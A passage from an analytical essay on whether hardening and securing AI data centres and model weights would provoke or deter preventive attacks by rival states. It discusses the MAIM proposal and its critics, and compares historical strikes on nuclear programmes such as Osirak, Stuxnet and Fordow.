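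The attacker would need an extremely complex plan to work the first time, because it could not test the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver the weapons. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He is more worried that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or undermine social cohesion.

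*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes a similar case about superintelligence. It considers speculative methods of attack, such as tiny AI-controlled drones that block missile launchers with small explosions. According to the paper, dozens of warheads might survive, and the victim would probably launch them. If an attack disabled 98 per cent of an arsenal of 600 warheads, for instance, 12 would remain.

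Nuclear weapons affect both sides of the decision rule. A trailing state that has them is less likely to lose its independence to a leader with better AI, so L is smaller. A state considering an attack on a nuclear-armed rival must also allow for nuclear retaliation, so C is larger. In the worked example, if war destroyed more than nine-tenths of the prize, the declining state would get less from fighting than from keeping the whole prize for a single year.

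Nuclear deterrence protects states less against pressure short of invasion. A state with far better AI might dominate trade and technology, or win over a rival's allies, without doing anything that would justify a nuclear response. The reasoning in Fearon's 1995 paper suggests that a rival could fear this peacetime decline enough to go to war, although nuclear weapons would make war much more dangerous. Deterrence may also do little to discourage covert sabotage.

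Fearon's argument is about what AGI could actually do, but leaders may believe something else. Mueller warns that a state might attack because it fears its rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if disarming it is technically impossible. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks such a state could feel an "imperative to strike first".

### Slow diffusion and other reasons for restraint

A new technology changes the balance of power only as armies and businesses learn to use it. If that takes many years, rivals have time to catch up and, as Clark notes, the risk of a preventive attack falls. The five-year version of the worked example illustrates this. AI that rapidly improved itself and then spread through the economy and the armed forces would be closer to the one-year version.

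Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI is unlikely to bring easy victories in war. Armies adapt to each other, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve, and a state with AGI would still face many of the problems that already make major wars hard to win decisively. Being first to develop AGI could therefore bring a smaller advantage than people expect. If policymakers believed this, they would have less reason to race or to keep their AI work secret.

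Experts disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, who wrote the opening essay of the 2025 collection, thinks the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI. She argues that a faster, more transparent race could make relations more stable. Brundage replies that speed encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Powell's model gives another reason for caution, since a faster race could also shift power more suddenly. Kreps's case is stronger if the race can become more transparent without speeding up.

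Shared dangers might also encourage restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and eventually includes the risks of misuse, proliferation and AI with the wrong goals. Those risks could give states reasons to cooperate on preventing the spread of AGI. Under the decision rule, however, a state that feared its rival would lose control of a superintelligence would also have more reason to attack, because attacking would avert a larger loss.

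*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war as one state approaches it, mainly because of the commitment problem. The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, though most of the wars it describes would be preventive. Its argument is most persuasive if superintelligence would quickly let its owner overpower every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Fearon and IAPS both think that would be difficult.

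## Would better-protected AI make an attack more or less likely?

Security can change all three terms in the decision rule. Hardening lowers q, the chance that an attack works. Secrecy can raise L, the loss a trailing state hopes to avert, because it removes an easy way of catching up. Strong computer security can raise C, the attacker's expected cost, if it leaves missiles as the only weapon that would work. Lowering q or raising C makes an attack less likely, while raising L makes one more likely, and a single measure can cause more than one of these changes.

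### How security could provoke an attack

A trailing state has less reason to attack if it expects to catch up anyway. In his IAPS paper on deterrence and superintelligence, Oscar Delaney gives this as one reason China might not attack American data centres. If China could keep stealing weights even while AI was rapidly improving itself, the United States might never gain a large lead. Theft-proof weights would remove that reassurance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work.

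The size of this effect depends on how much theft would help. China has stayed roughly four to ten months behind without any confirmed theft of frontier weights, so its leaders may not think their position depends on stealing them. Russia has fewer other ways to catch up, but it would struggle to find enough chips to run a stolen model at scale. Theft would matter more if a stolen model could do AI research by itself.

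Secrecy also leaves a trailing state to guess how far ahead the leader is. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service. American analysts might conclude that China is surging ahead, and the United States might sabotage a harmless project. A state that fears permanent domination may prefer to risk that mistake rather than overlook a real threat. A rival that expects this reasoning has a motive to attack first.

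But secrecy can also protect a project, because a rival won't bomb a laboratory it doesn't know about. A rival's doubt about whether a state has a project makes that state safer if it has one, but less safe if it doesn't.

Good computer security could also block quiet forms of sabotage and leave only violent ones. Delaney ranks the actions China might take by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs, followed by hiring criminals to cut cables and assassinating researchers. The most severe are missile strikes and nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the United States. Better network security makes the cyberattacks less likely to work but does not stop missile strikes.

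Under the decision rule, blocking sabotage moves a state up this list to bombing only when its leaders already think that bombing is better than doing nothing. Suppose sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of averting a loss of 30 points but loses the state 5 whether or not it works, while bombing has a 60 per cent chance of averting a loss of 60 but loses the state 30 in either case. Sabotage is worth 10 points (0.5 × 30 − 5) and bombing 6 (0.6 × 60 − 30), so the state chooses sabotage. If better security cuts the chance of successful sabotage to 10 per cent, sabotage is worth −2 points and the state bombs instead. But if bombing loses the state 40 points, it is worth −4 and the state does neither.

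An attack can be more likely before protections are finished than after. A rival that sees a data centre being moved underground may strike while its weapons can still reach the machines. Israeli leaders had a similar concern about Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which is inside a mountain. A rival would probably have plenty of warning, because burying large data centres and developing the special chips in the draft SL5 standard would both take years.

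### How security could deter an attack

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on AI development into three groups. A state can make an attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish it, or reward a rival for leaving things as they are. Security mostly makes success less likely, but it can also help with punishment, because careful monitoring gives the victim a better chance of identifying who was behind a covert attack.

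Spreading a project across several sites can make an attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of disabling any one data centre, and the project can continue if a single site survives. The attacker's chance of stopping the project is 80 per cent with one site, 33 per cent with five (0.8^5) and 11 per cent with ten. These figures assume that the outcome of each strike is independent of the others. A flaw in software that all the sites share would make dispersal much less useful against hackers.

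Secure weights also remove one reason for attacking, the fear of what third parties might do with a stolen model. China might tolerate an American model that helps design pathogens as long as it stays under American control, but not if a terrorist group could copy it. In that case, part of L comes from the leader's carelessness rather than its ambition. Theft-proof weights reduce that part but raise the part that comes from falling behind.

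### The decision rule with different kinds of protection

In this invented example, an attack always loses the attacker 15 points. At first the trailing state can steal the leader's weights, so it expects to lose only 20 points from being behind. When the leader makes its weights theft-proof, the trailing state's expected loss rises to 60 points. Hardening then cuts the chance of a successful attack from 60 to 20 per cent.

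| Leader's protection | q | L | q × L | C | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights can be stolen, facilities exposed | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 15 | No |
| Weights theft-proof, facilities exposed | 0.6 | 60 | 36 | 15 | Yes |
| Weights theft-proof, facilities hardened | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | 15 | No |
| Weights theft-proof, hardening a year away | 0.6 now, 0.2 later | 60 | 36 now, 12 later | 15 | Yes, but only now |

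The leader is safe from attack with weak protection and with complete protection, but not in between. It would do better to harden its facilities before it secures its weights. With the facilities hardened and the weights still easy to steal, an attack is worth only 4 points before costs (0.2 × 20). Securing the weights afterwards raises that to 12, still below the attack's cost of 15. This only works if the rival doesn't look ahead. A rival that expects the weights to become theft-proof may count the larger loss before the hardening is finished. In this example, attacking the exposed facilities pays if the rival expects to lose more than 25 points.

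A deadline also gives a state less reason to wait for better information. Suppose the trailing state faces an even chance of losing 120 points or nothing, instead of a certain loss of 60, and will learn which within a year. If it attacks now, it gains 21 points on average (0.6 × 60 − 15). If the facilities will still be exposed in a year, it does better to wait and attack only if the project proves dangerous, which gains it 28.5 points on average (0.5 × (0.6 × 120 − 15)). If hardening will be complete by then, waiting gains it only 4.5 points (0.5 × (0.2 × 120 − 15)), so it attacks now, even though it might have learned that it had nothing to fear.

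### The numbers nobody knows

Engineers could start to estimate q from the thickness of a roof or the number of spare sites. L is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what future AI can do and what its owner would do with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a rival might doubt whether AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, it would count only an eighth of the full loss. The paper uses this uncertainty to argue that a strategy of restraint could work.

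Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI in *AI and International Security*, and none was confident that they could predict how AI would affect relations between states. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. The paper gives an example of a possible shock in which research into undersea sensing speeds up tenfold, which could make nuclear missile submarines easier to find long before navies planned to replace them.

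The example above also assumes a figure for how much L rises when the weights become secure, which may be its least certain number. That rise depends on the value of a lead and the share of it that theft would have removed. If theft-proof weights raised L from 20 to only 24 points, rather than to 60, an attack would be worth 14.4 points before subtracting the harm to the attacker, and still wouldn't be worthwhile. That harm is uncertain too, because a small attack might stay small or lead to a nuclear war.

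### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known case for leaving AI partly unprotected in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone has superintelligence could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it. Either would threaten its rivals' survival.
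2. Rivals will therefore try to disable any project that seems likely to get there.
3. They are able to, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security.
4. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that states are already in this position, and propose ways to make it more stable. States would agree on a ladder of responses, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They would build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one, eventually through AI-assisted inspections.

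The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power knows that the other could retaliate after any attack. Under MAIM, a state instead sabotages its rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

*Superintelligence Strategy* advises states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage by one another. It cites as precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's weapons. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain states, and that threat would not restrain a state that could withstand it. The paper also describes burying data centres as slow and expensive, which would hold back any state that tried it during a race.

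They argue that companies should protect their weights from terrorists and other rogue groups, who might use a stolen model to make a biological weapon. They thought keeping the weights from a superpower was implausible in any case, and some access helps rivals see what a project is doing. This would probably mean security around SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale. If the press reports of December 2026 are right, OpenAI and Anthropic are already near the bottom of that range.

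Security that could withstand a superpower looks less implausible now. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings with strict internal partitions and one-way data links that would protect models in use from advanced state attackers. RAND says developers could build them today with proven technology. The design covers only the use of finished models, so it doesn't show that a company could protect a whole research and training programme to the same standard. But it does make leaving weights where a superpower could steal them more of a choice.

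That choice has a drawback, because a company can't easily let a foreign spy look without also letting the spy steal or interfere. Arnold observes that watching a rival's progress involves much the same activity as stealing its secrets. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, accepts this and says stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. A state that can reach the weights might also plant a hidden flaw in them, which could leave the owner unable to trust its own model. Official inspections would let rivals see more while giving them less chance to do damage.

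### Seeing a rival's progress and drawing a line

Arnold doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but progress also comes from new algorithms and better use of data. He cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might also arrive faster than spies could report it, or come from one of a dozen laboratories with staff in many places. Trying to find out would also cause trouble, because both sides would respond with more secrecy, more counter-espionage and perhaps false information about their progress.

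Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the alternative is a calm, open race. It is a weaker defence of acting on the threat before inspections exist, because a state that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects does more harm when it misjudges one than a state that only watches.

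The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten sabotage until it knows what its rival is doing. MIRI thinks states might have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, which would be closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with ordinary spying and become more precise as states agree on better ways to check on each other. It is hard to say whether deterrence could survive that early period.

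MIRI's larger complaint is about red lines, the points at which sabotage would begin. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. MIRI considers this dangerously late, since a rival might have little time to notice and respond. An earlier line is hard to draw because a model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research. Developers can't predict exactly how good a model will be, and they can improve it after training. A state could move forward in small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war.

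In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that a threat can work without a precise line for when retaliation would follow. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

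Progress since then gives some support to both sides. AI agents came to lead a much larger share of Anthropic's research during 2026, with no obvious moment when a rival should have objected, which is the gradual advance MIRI feared. But Anthropic published figures on the change, so a rival didn't need spies to learn about it. A state that feared sabotage would probably disclose less.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres, which inspectors could observe more easily. This would mean giving up or delaying many of the benefits of advanced AI, which most governments currently don't accept, though MIRI does.

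### Would sabotage work, and what might follow?

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good copy if someone tampers with the training. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere.

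In their RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic difficulty. As Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 points and a sabotaged project wastes an investment of 20. If sabotage works 60 per cent of the time, racing is still worth 28 points on average (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20). The threat deters only if sabotage works more than 83 per cent of the time. Few of the methods that MIRI and Wildeford and Delaney discuss seem that reliable.

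Hendrycks and Khoja don't think MAIM has to stop every project to be useful. A state under threat would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It would also learn from mild sabotage which kinds of work its rivals found most alarming, and it might choose safer ones. If it hardened its facilities and ignored every warning, its rivals would have ample evidence of its "belligerent intentions". Hardening could therefore be dangerous under MAIM. A government might bury a data centre because it feared sabotage, and its rivals would see this as proof that they were right to threaten it.

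The critics worry most about escalation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Wildeford and Delaney think China might hesitate to launch even a cyberattack on an important AI project. Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough with something close to paranoia. The RAND commentary called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

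Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that escalating in small steps gives both sides a chance to stop, and that what seems unthinkable now may come to seem normal, as mutual assured destruction did. They also reject RAND's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", because in their view the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. States might well accept that principle and still disagree about which of them is seeking dominance.

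Hendrycks and Khoja are at least partly right about attribution. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state may not know who attacked it, which would undermine a system based on retaliation. MAIM doesn't need retaliation, since anonymous sabotage delays a project just as much. But an anonymous attack can still start a war if the victim blames the wrong country. The victim also can't learn from it whose red line it has crossed, which is one of the things Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to convey.

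### Delaney's estimates

Delaney later broke MAIM down into three premises and used his own judgement to estimate the probability of each, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China trails. Each estimate is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the three gives the probability that all of them are.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Chance that every premise so far holds |
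|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China acts, and its attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

The first premise holds only if China sees the danger coming. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely and notice a rapid improvement that lasts months or years. However, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr similarly writes that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If they keep that view, China may never feel threatened enough to attack, whatever the United States does about security.

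Delaney expects China to act because it wouldn't trust the United States to respect Chinese sovereignty once nothing forced the United States to. But China might hold back because it would fear retaliation, might hope to catch up, and would have to do something far outside current practice. He thinks a war over Taiwan would make attacks on American data centres seem less outlandish.

The American response to Chinese sabotage would depend partly on what China offered. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But if China was frightened enough to attack, it might also be willing to limit its own AI in return for American limits. Delaney thinks most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than win total dominance, though leaders might see any compromise as weakness.

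His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China's attacks cause a long delay and the United States doesn't back down (0.42 × 0.4). That is not much lower than the 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as a restraint. This outcome doesn't have to mean war, because the attacks might be cyberattacks and the United States might simply carry on. The estimates seem to conflict with Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive war is unlikely, but the two can be consistent if most sabotage stays well short of war.

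### Whether to harden

Delaney doesn't say whether the United States should welcome MAIM. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to keep control of superintelligence without a long slowdown, and how much worse or better the future would be if China helped shape it. Someone who thinks control is nearly impossible without a slowdown might want one even at a serious risk of fighting.

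His advice on security therefore depends on whether people prefer MAIM or an American race. He advises those who prefer MAIM not to pursue "cybersecurity level 5", apparently meaning RAND's SL5. With weaker security, rivals could see more of what American projects were doing and could stop them with cyberattacks, which would make missile strikes less likely. He advises those who prefer a race to harden data centres in advance, invest in ways of training one model across many sites, and threaten severe retaliation for any attack. He says they should also try to convince China that the United States doesn't plan to crush it.

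RAND's researchers recommend hardening for a different reason. They want to make an attack pointless, whether or not the United States wins the race. In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash call for "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that progress towards AGI doesn't depend on a few vulnerable places. Mazarr would combine concealment, dispersal and hardening with a promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

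Both camps draw on the Cold War. *Superintelligence Strategy* points to the treaty that limited missile defences, while Mazarr points to the weapons that each side kept safe from a surprise attack. The two policies were compatible because the superpowers left their cities exposed but protected their missiles in silos and submarines. Which policy applies to a data centre depends on what it does for its owner. If it lets its owner dominate other countries, protecting it is like building a missile defence, and rivals have reason to object. If it mainly helps its owner keep up, protecting it is more like hardening a silo, and makes a surprise attack less tempting for everyone.

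Mazarr's advice follows from his belief that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. No single data centre would then decide the balance of power, so a rival could tolerate a well-protected one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that AI research without people could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage, which would give a rival much more to fear from a project it can't reach. In the worked example, hardening still deters an attack once it is complete, because a 20 per cent chance of preventing a 60-point loss is worth only 12 points, and the rival would lose 15 points by attacking. If the loss to be prevented were 100 points, the same chance would be worth 20 points, and an attack would be worthwhile.

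Hardening and secrecy don't have to go together. The United States could harden its data centres but let China see broadly what it was doing with them, which would lower q without forcing China to assume the worst. It could also keep its projects secret but leave them vulnerable to attack, which is the most dangerous combination in the example. RAND's researchers mostly recommend resilience along with some form of reassurance, while the MAIM proposal combines visibility with continued vulnerability. Both approaches would let states see more of each other's AI, but they differ on whether states should also be able to destroy it.

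## What does the history of attacks on nuclear programmes show?

Governments have attacked rivals' nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941, and have called off other planned attacks. These cases are the closest thing to a test of the claim that protecting a technology can provoke an attack on it. Some targets were in the open, some were secret and some were deep inside mountains. The attackers often knew that their chance of success was shrinking.

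### What predicts an attack

The main statistical study is *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps. It covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They count a use of force as an attack only if a government approved it and its aim was to delay the target's acquisition of a bomb.

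It can be hard to judge whether an attack was meant to stop a nuclear programme. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, but according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the bombing was part of a wider campaign against economic targets. Cases where a state seriously considered an attack are even harder to count. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. Historians learn of such plans only when officials talk or archives open, so the list is probably incomplete.

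Fuhrmann and Kreps found that three conditions made a state more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another state's nuclear programme: a history of violent conflict with the target, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and foreign policy interests that diverged from the target's. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation seemed to make little difference. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same result for violent conflict. Fuhrmann and Kreps had estimated that effect at 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. Past conflict clearly matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

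Fuhrmann's later survey gives a larger role to the consequences an attacker expects to face. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation. Such concerns may stop particular attacks even if they don't predict attacks well across all the cases.

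Most of the attacks took place during wars that had already begun for other reasons. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941: Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The 2007 raid came after the period covered by the 2010 study. A state already at war has less to lose by attacking a reactor, so the wartime cases are weak evidence of whether a new bunker could start a war.

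Protection matters mainly because it affects an attack's chance of success, and none of the three conditions concerns it. Israel succeeded in Iraq and Syria because each country had concentrated its programme at one site. The United States did less well against Iraq in 1991 because it didn't know which facilities existed or where they were. Whether protection also gives rivals a reason to hurry has to be judged from the individual cases.

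### The American monopoly and Soviet secrecy

While the United States was the only nuclear power, some Americans wanted to keep it that way by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Calls for preventive strikes continued into the 1950s, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

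No president acted on proposals for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. NSC-68, a strategy paper written for President Truman in 1950, argued that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. It also estimated that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

Soviet secrecy probably made an attack less likely, because American leaders didn't know how little time they had. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. American planners also didn't know where all the Soviet plants were. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that can't see its rival's project may attack on suspicion alone. The United States strongly suspected the Soviet Union of building a bomb but did not attack, though probably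 more because its own arsenal was small and the Soviet army was large than because of Soviet secrecy.

### China in 1963 and 1969

President Kennedy came closer to ordering a strike on China. In the early 1960s his officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese nuclear plants, or sending saboteurs from Taiwan to destroy them. In 1963 an American envoy in Moscow raised China's programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. American satellites had already photographed some of the main sites, so finding a target was not the main obstacle. Officials under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, concluded that a strike would delay the programme by only a few years and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risk. In the decision rule's terms, they expected a strike to avert a small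 loss (L) at a high cost (C). China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

In 1969 the Soviet Union considered an attack. After deadly border clashes with China that year, Soviet officials asked other governments, including the US government, how they would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. China had a hydrogen bomb by then but few means of delivering it. It was also building a second set of nuclear plants in its mountainous interior, some of them underground.

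The Soviet Union didn't strike, and China agreed to resume talks about the border. The threat may have been partly a bluff to bring about those talks. The new plants would eventually have made an attack harder, but the crisis grew out of fighting over territory. Soviet leaders also had a strong reason to hold back, because an attack could have led to a long war against a nuclear-armed country. Of all the nuclear cases, this one most resembles the present rivalry between the United States and China, because both states were large and had nuclear weapons.

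### Osirak and the programme that followed

Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, had almost no protection beyond air defences. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes, and it was subject to safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog. Iranian aircraft damaged the reactor slightly in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran. Israel destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

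Israel had a deadline for bombing the Iraqi reactor. Its government said that no Israeli government could order an attack once the reactor was running, because bombing it could then spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The deadline hastened the raid, as the completion of a bunker might, but it arose from the reactor's fuel rather than from any effort to protect the reactor.

After the raid, France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme, which made the reactor hard to replace. But *Revisiting Osirak*, a history based on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and the new programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was nearly able to build a bomb. Some of the programme's facilities survived the American bombing of 1991 because the United States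 did not know about them.

Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to hide a nuclear programme that had been fairly visible and easy to destroy. Nobody can know whether Israel gained from this, because that depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor.

Syria secretly built a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help, and Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it began operating. President George W. Bush, whom Israel had first asked to carry out the raid, later wrote that destroying the building would have been easy militarily but politically damaging. Secrecy delayed the attack until Israel discovered the reactor, but then left Syria worse off. Syria bulldozed the remains so that inspectors would learn less, rather than presenting itself as a victim, and few leaders condemned Israel.

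### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm shows how sabotage can take the place of bombing. It attacked centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to raise the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The plant had underground halls, and because its network was cut off from the internet, the worm spread partly on USB drives. It found the centrifuges' controllers and changed the speed of the rotors while showing the operators normal readings. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009. It replaced them within months, and its output of enriched uranium kept rising.

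Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged the operation. American officials told reporters that the two governments had built the worm together, partly because the United States wanted to persuade Israel there was an alternative to an air strike. Burying the halls made bombing harder, but the expected consequences of an open war were probably the better reason to choose sabotage. The isolated network delayed the attackers but did not stop them.

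Security researchers exposed the Stuxnet worm in 2010, and Israel's public threats to bomb Iran intensified over the next two years. This sequence fits the argument that a state may turn to bombing once its rival has blocked covert methods. However, the uranium enrichment plant at Fordow had by then given Israel another reason to threaten Iran.

### Fordow and the "zone of immunity"

Iran secretly built the Fordow plant near the city of Qom and disclosed it in 2009, after Western governments had learned of it. *Why is Iran's Fordow nuclear site in Israel's crosshairs?*, in the Express Tribune, links its construction to the lesson of Osirak. The plant covers about 54,000 square feet and held some 3,000 centrifuges, according to *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

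Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, argued in 2011 and 2012 that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity". The Jerusalem Post's *Barak Intl community starts to accept zone of immunity* explains this as the point at which Iran would have everything it needed for a weapon too far underground for Israeli bombs to reach. The argument had four steps:

1. Israel could destroy only facilities above a certain depth, and only a limited number of them.
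2. Iran was adding sites and moving centrifuges into Fordow.
3. Once enough of the programme was out of reach, Iran could finish a bomb whenever it liked.
4. Israel therefore had to decide whether to attack before that point, even if Iran had not yet decided to build a bomb.

In remarks quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Barak said that Iran's supreme leader had not ordered a weapon and preferred to reach immunity from attack first. In a speech quoted in Emptywheel's *Bunker Busters*, he set the deadline for a strike at the point when dispersal and protection would make one impractical, not at a decision to build a weapon. His deadline thus depended on construction work visible to satellites rather than on Iranian intentions, which were hard to discover.

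He estimated that about nine months remained. The Washington Institute noted that no Israeli official had said so clearly before that technical limits might close the window for an attack. The New York Times' *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (2012), based partly on an interview with Barak, brought the argument to a much wider audience.

The date after which bombing could no longer stop Iran's programme depended on whose bombs were used, because the United States had much heavier ones than Israel. For Israel, the date may already have passed. In *Barak: Iran's nuclear program nearing 'immunity zone'*, Katz reports that Barak had already said a conventional strike could not destroy Fordow. It was still unclear how much of the programme Iran would move there. In *What is the zone of immunity?*, the British defence research institute RUSI asked whether the concept was useful at all.

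### What happened after the deadline

Israel did not attack. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) describes how Israel's repeated signals of an imminent strike alarmed American officials, who feared a regional war and worked to prevent one. The Jewish Press (2012) recounts that Barak backed away from the deadline in an interview with a British newspaper in late 2012. Iran had turned part of its medium-enriched uranium into fuel for a research reactor, which made it harder to use in a weapon. By then Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had drawn a red line at the United Nations based on how much uranium Iran enriched rather than how deep its plants were.

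Iran did not use its new protection to build a bomb. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, it stopped enriching uranium at Fordow and accepted close inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow the next year.

The depth of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant seems to have helped delay an Israeli attack by about thirteen years, because it limited what Israel could achieve alone. American opposition also held Israel back, and Israel may have made some of its threats to encourage tougher sanctions. But events after 2012 are evidence against the claim that a rival must strike before protection is complete or lose its chance for good. Diplomacy restricted activity at Fordow when Israeli bombs couldn't reach it, and the United States later bombed the plant.

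### The strikes of June 2025

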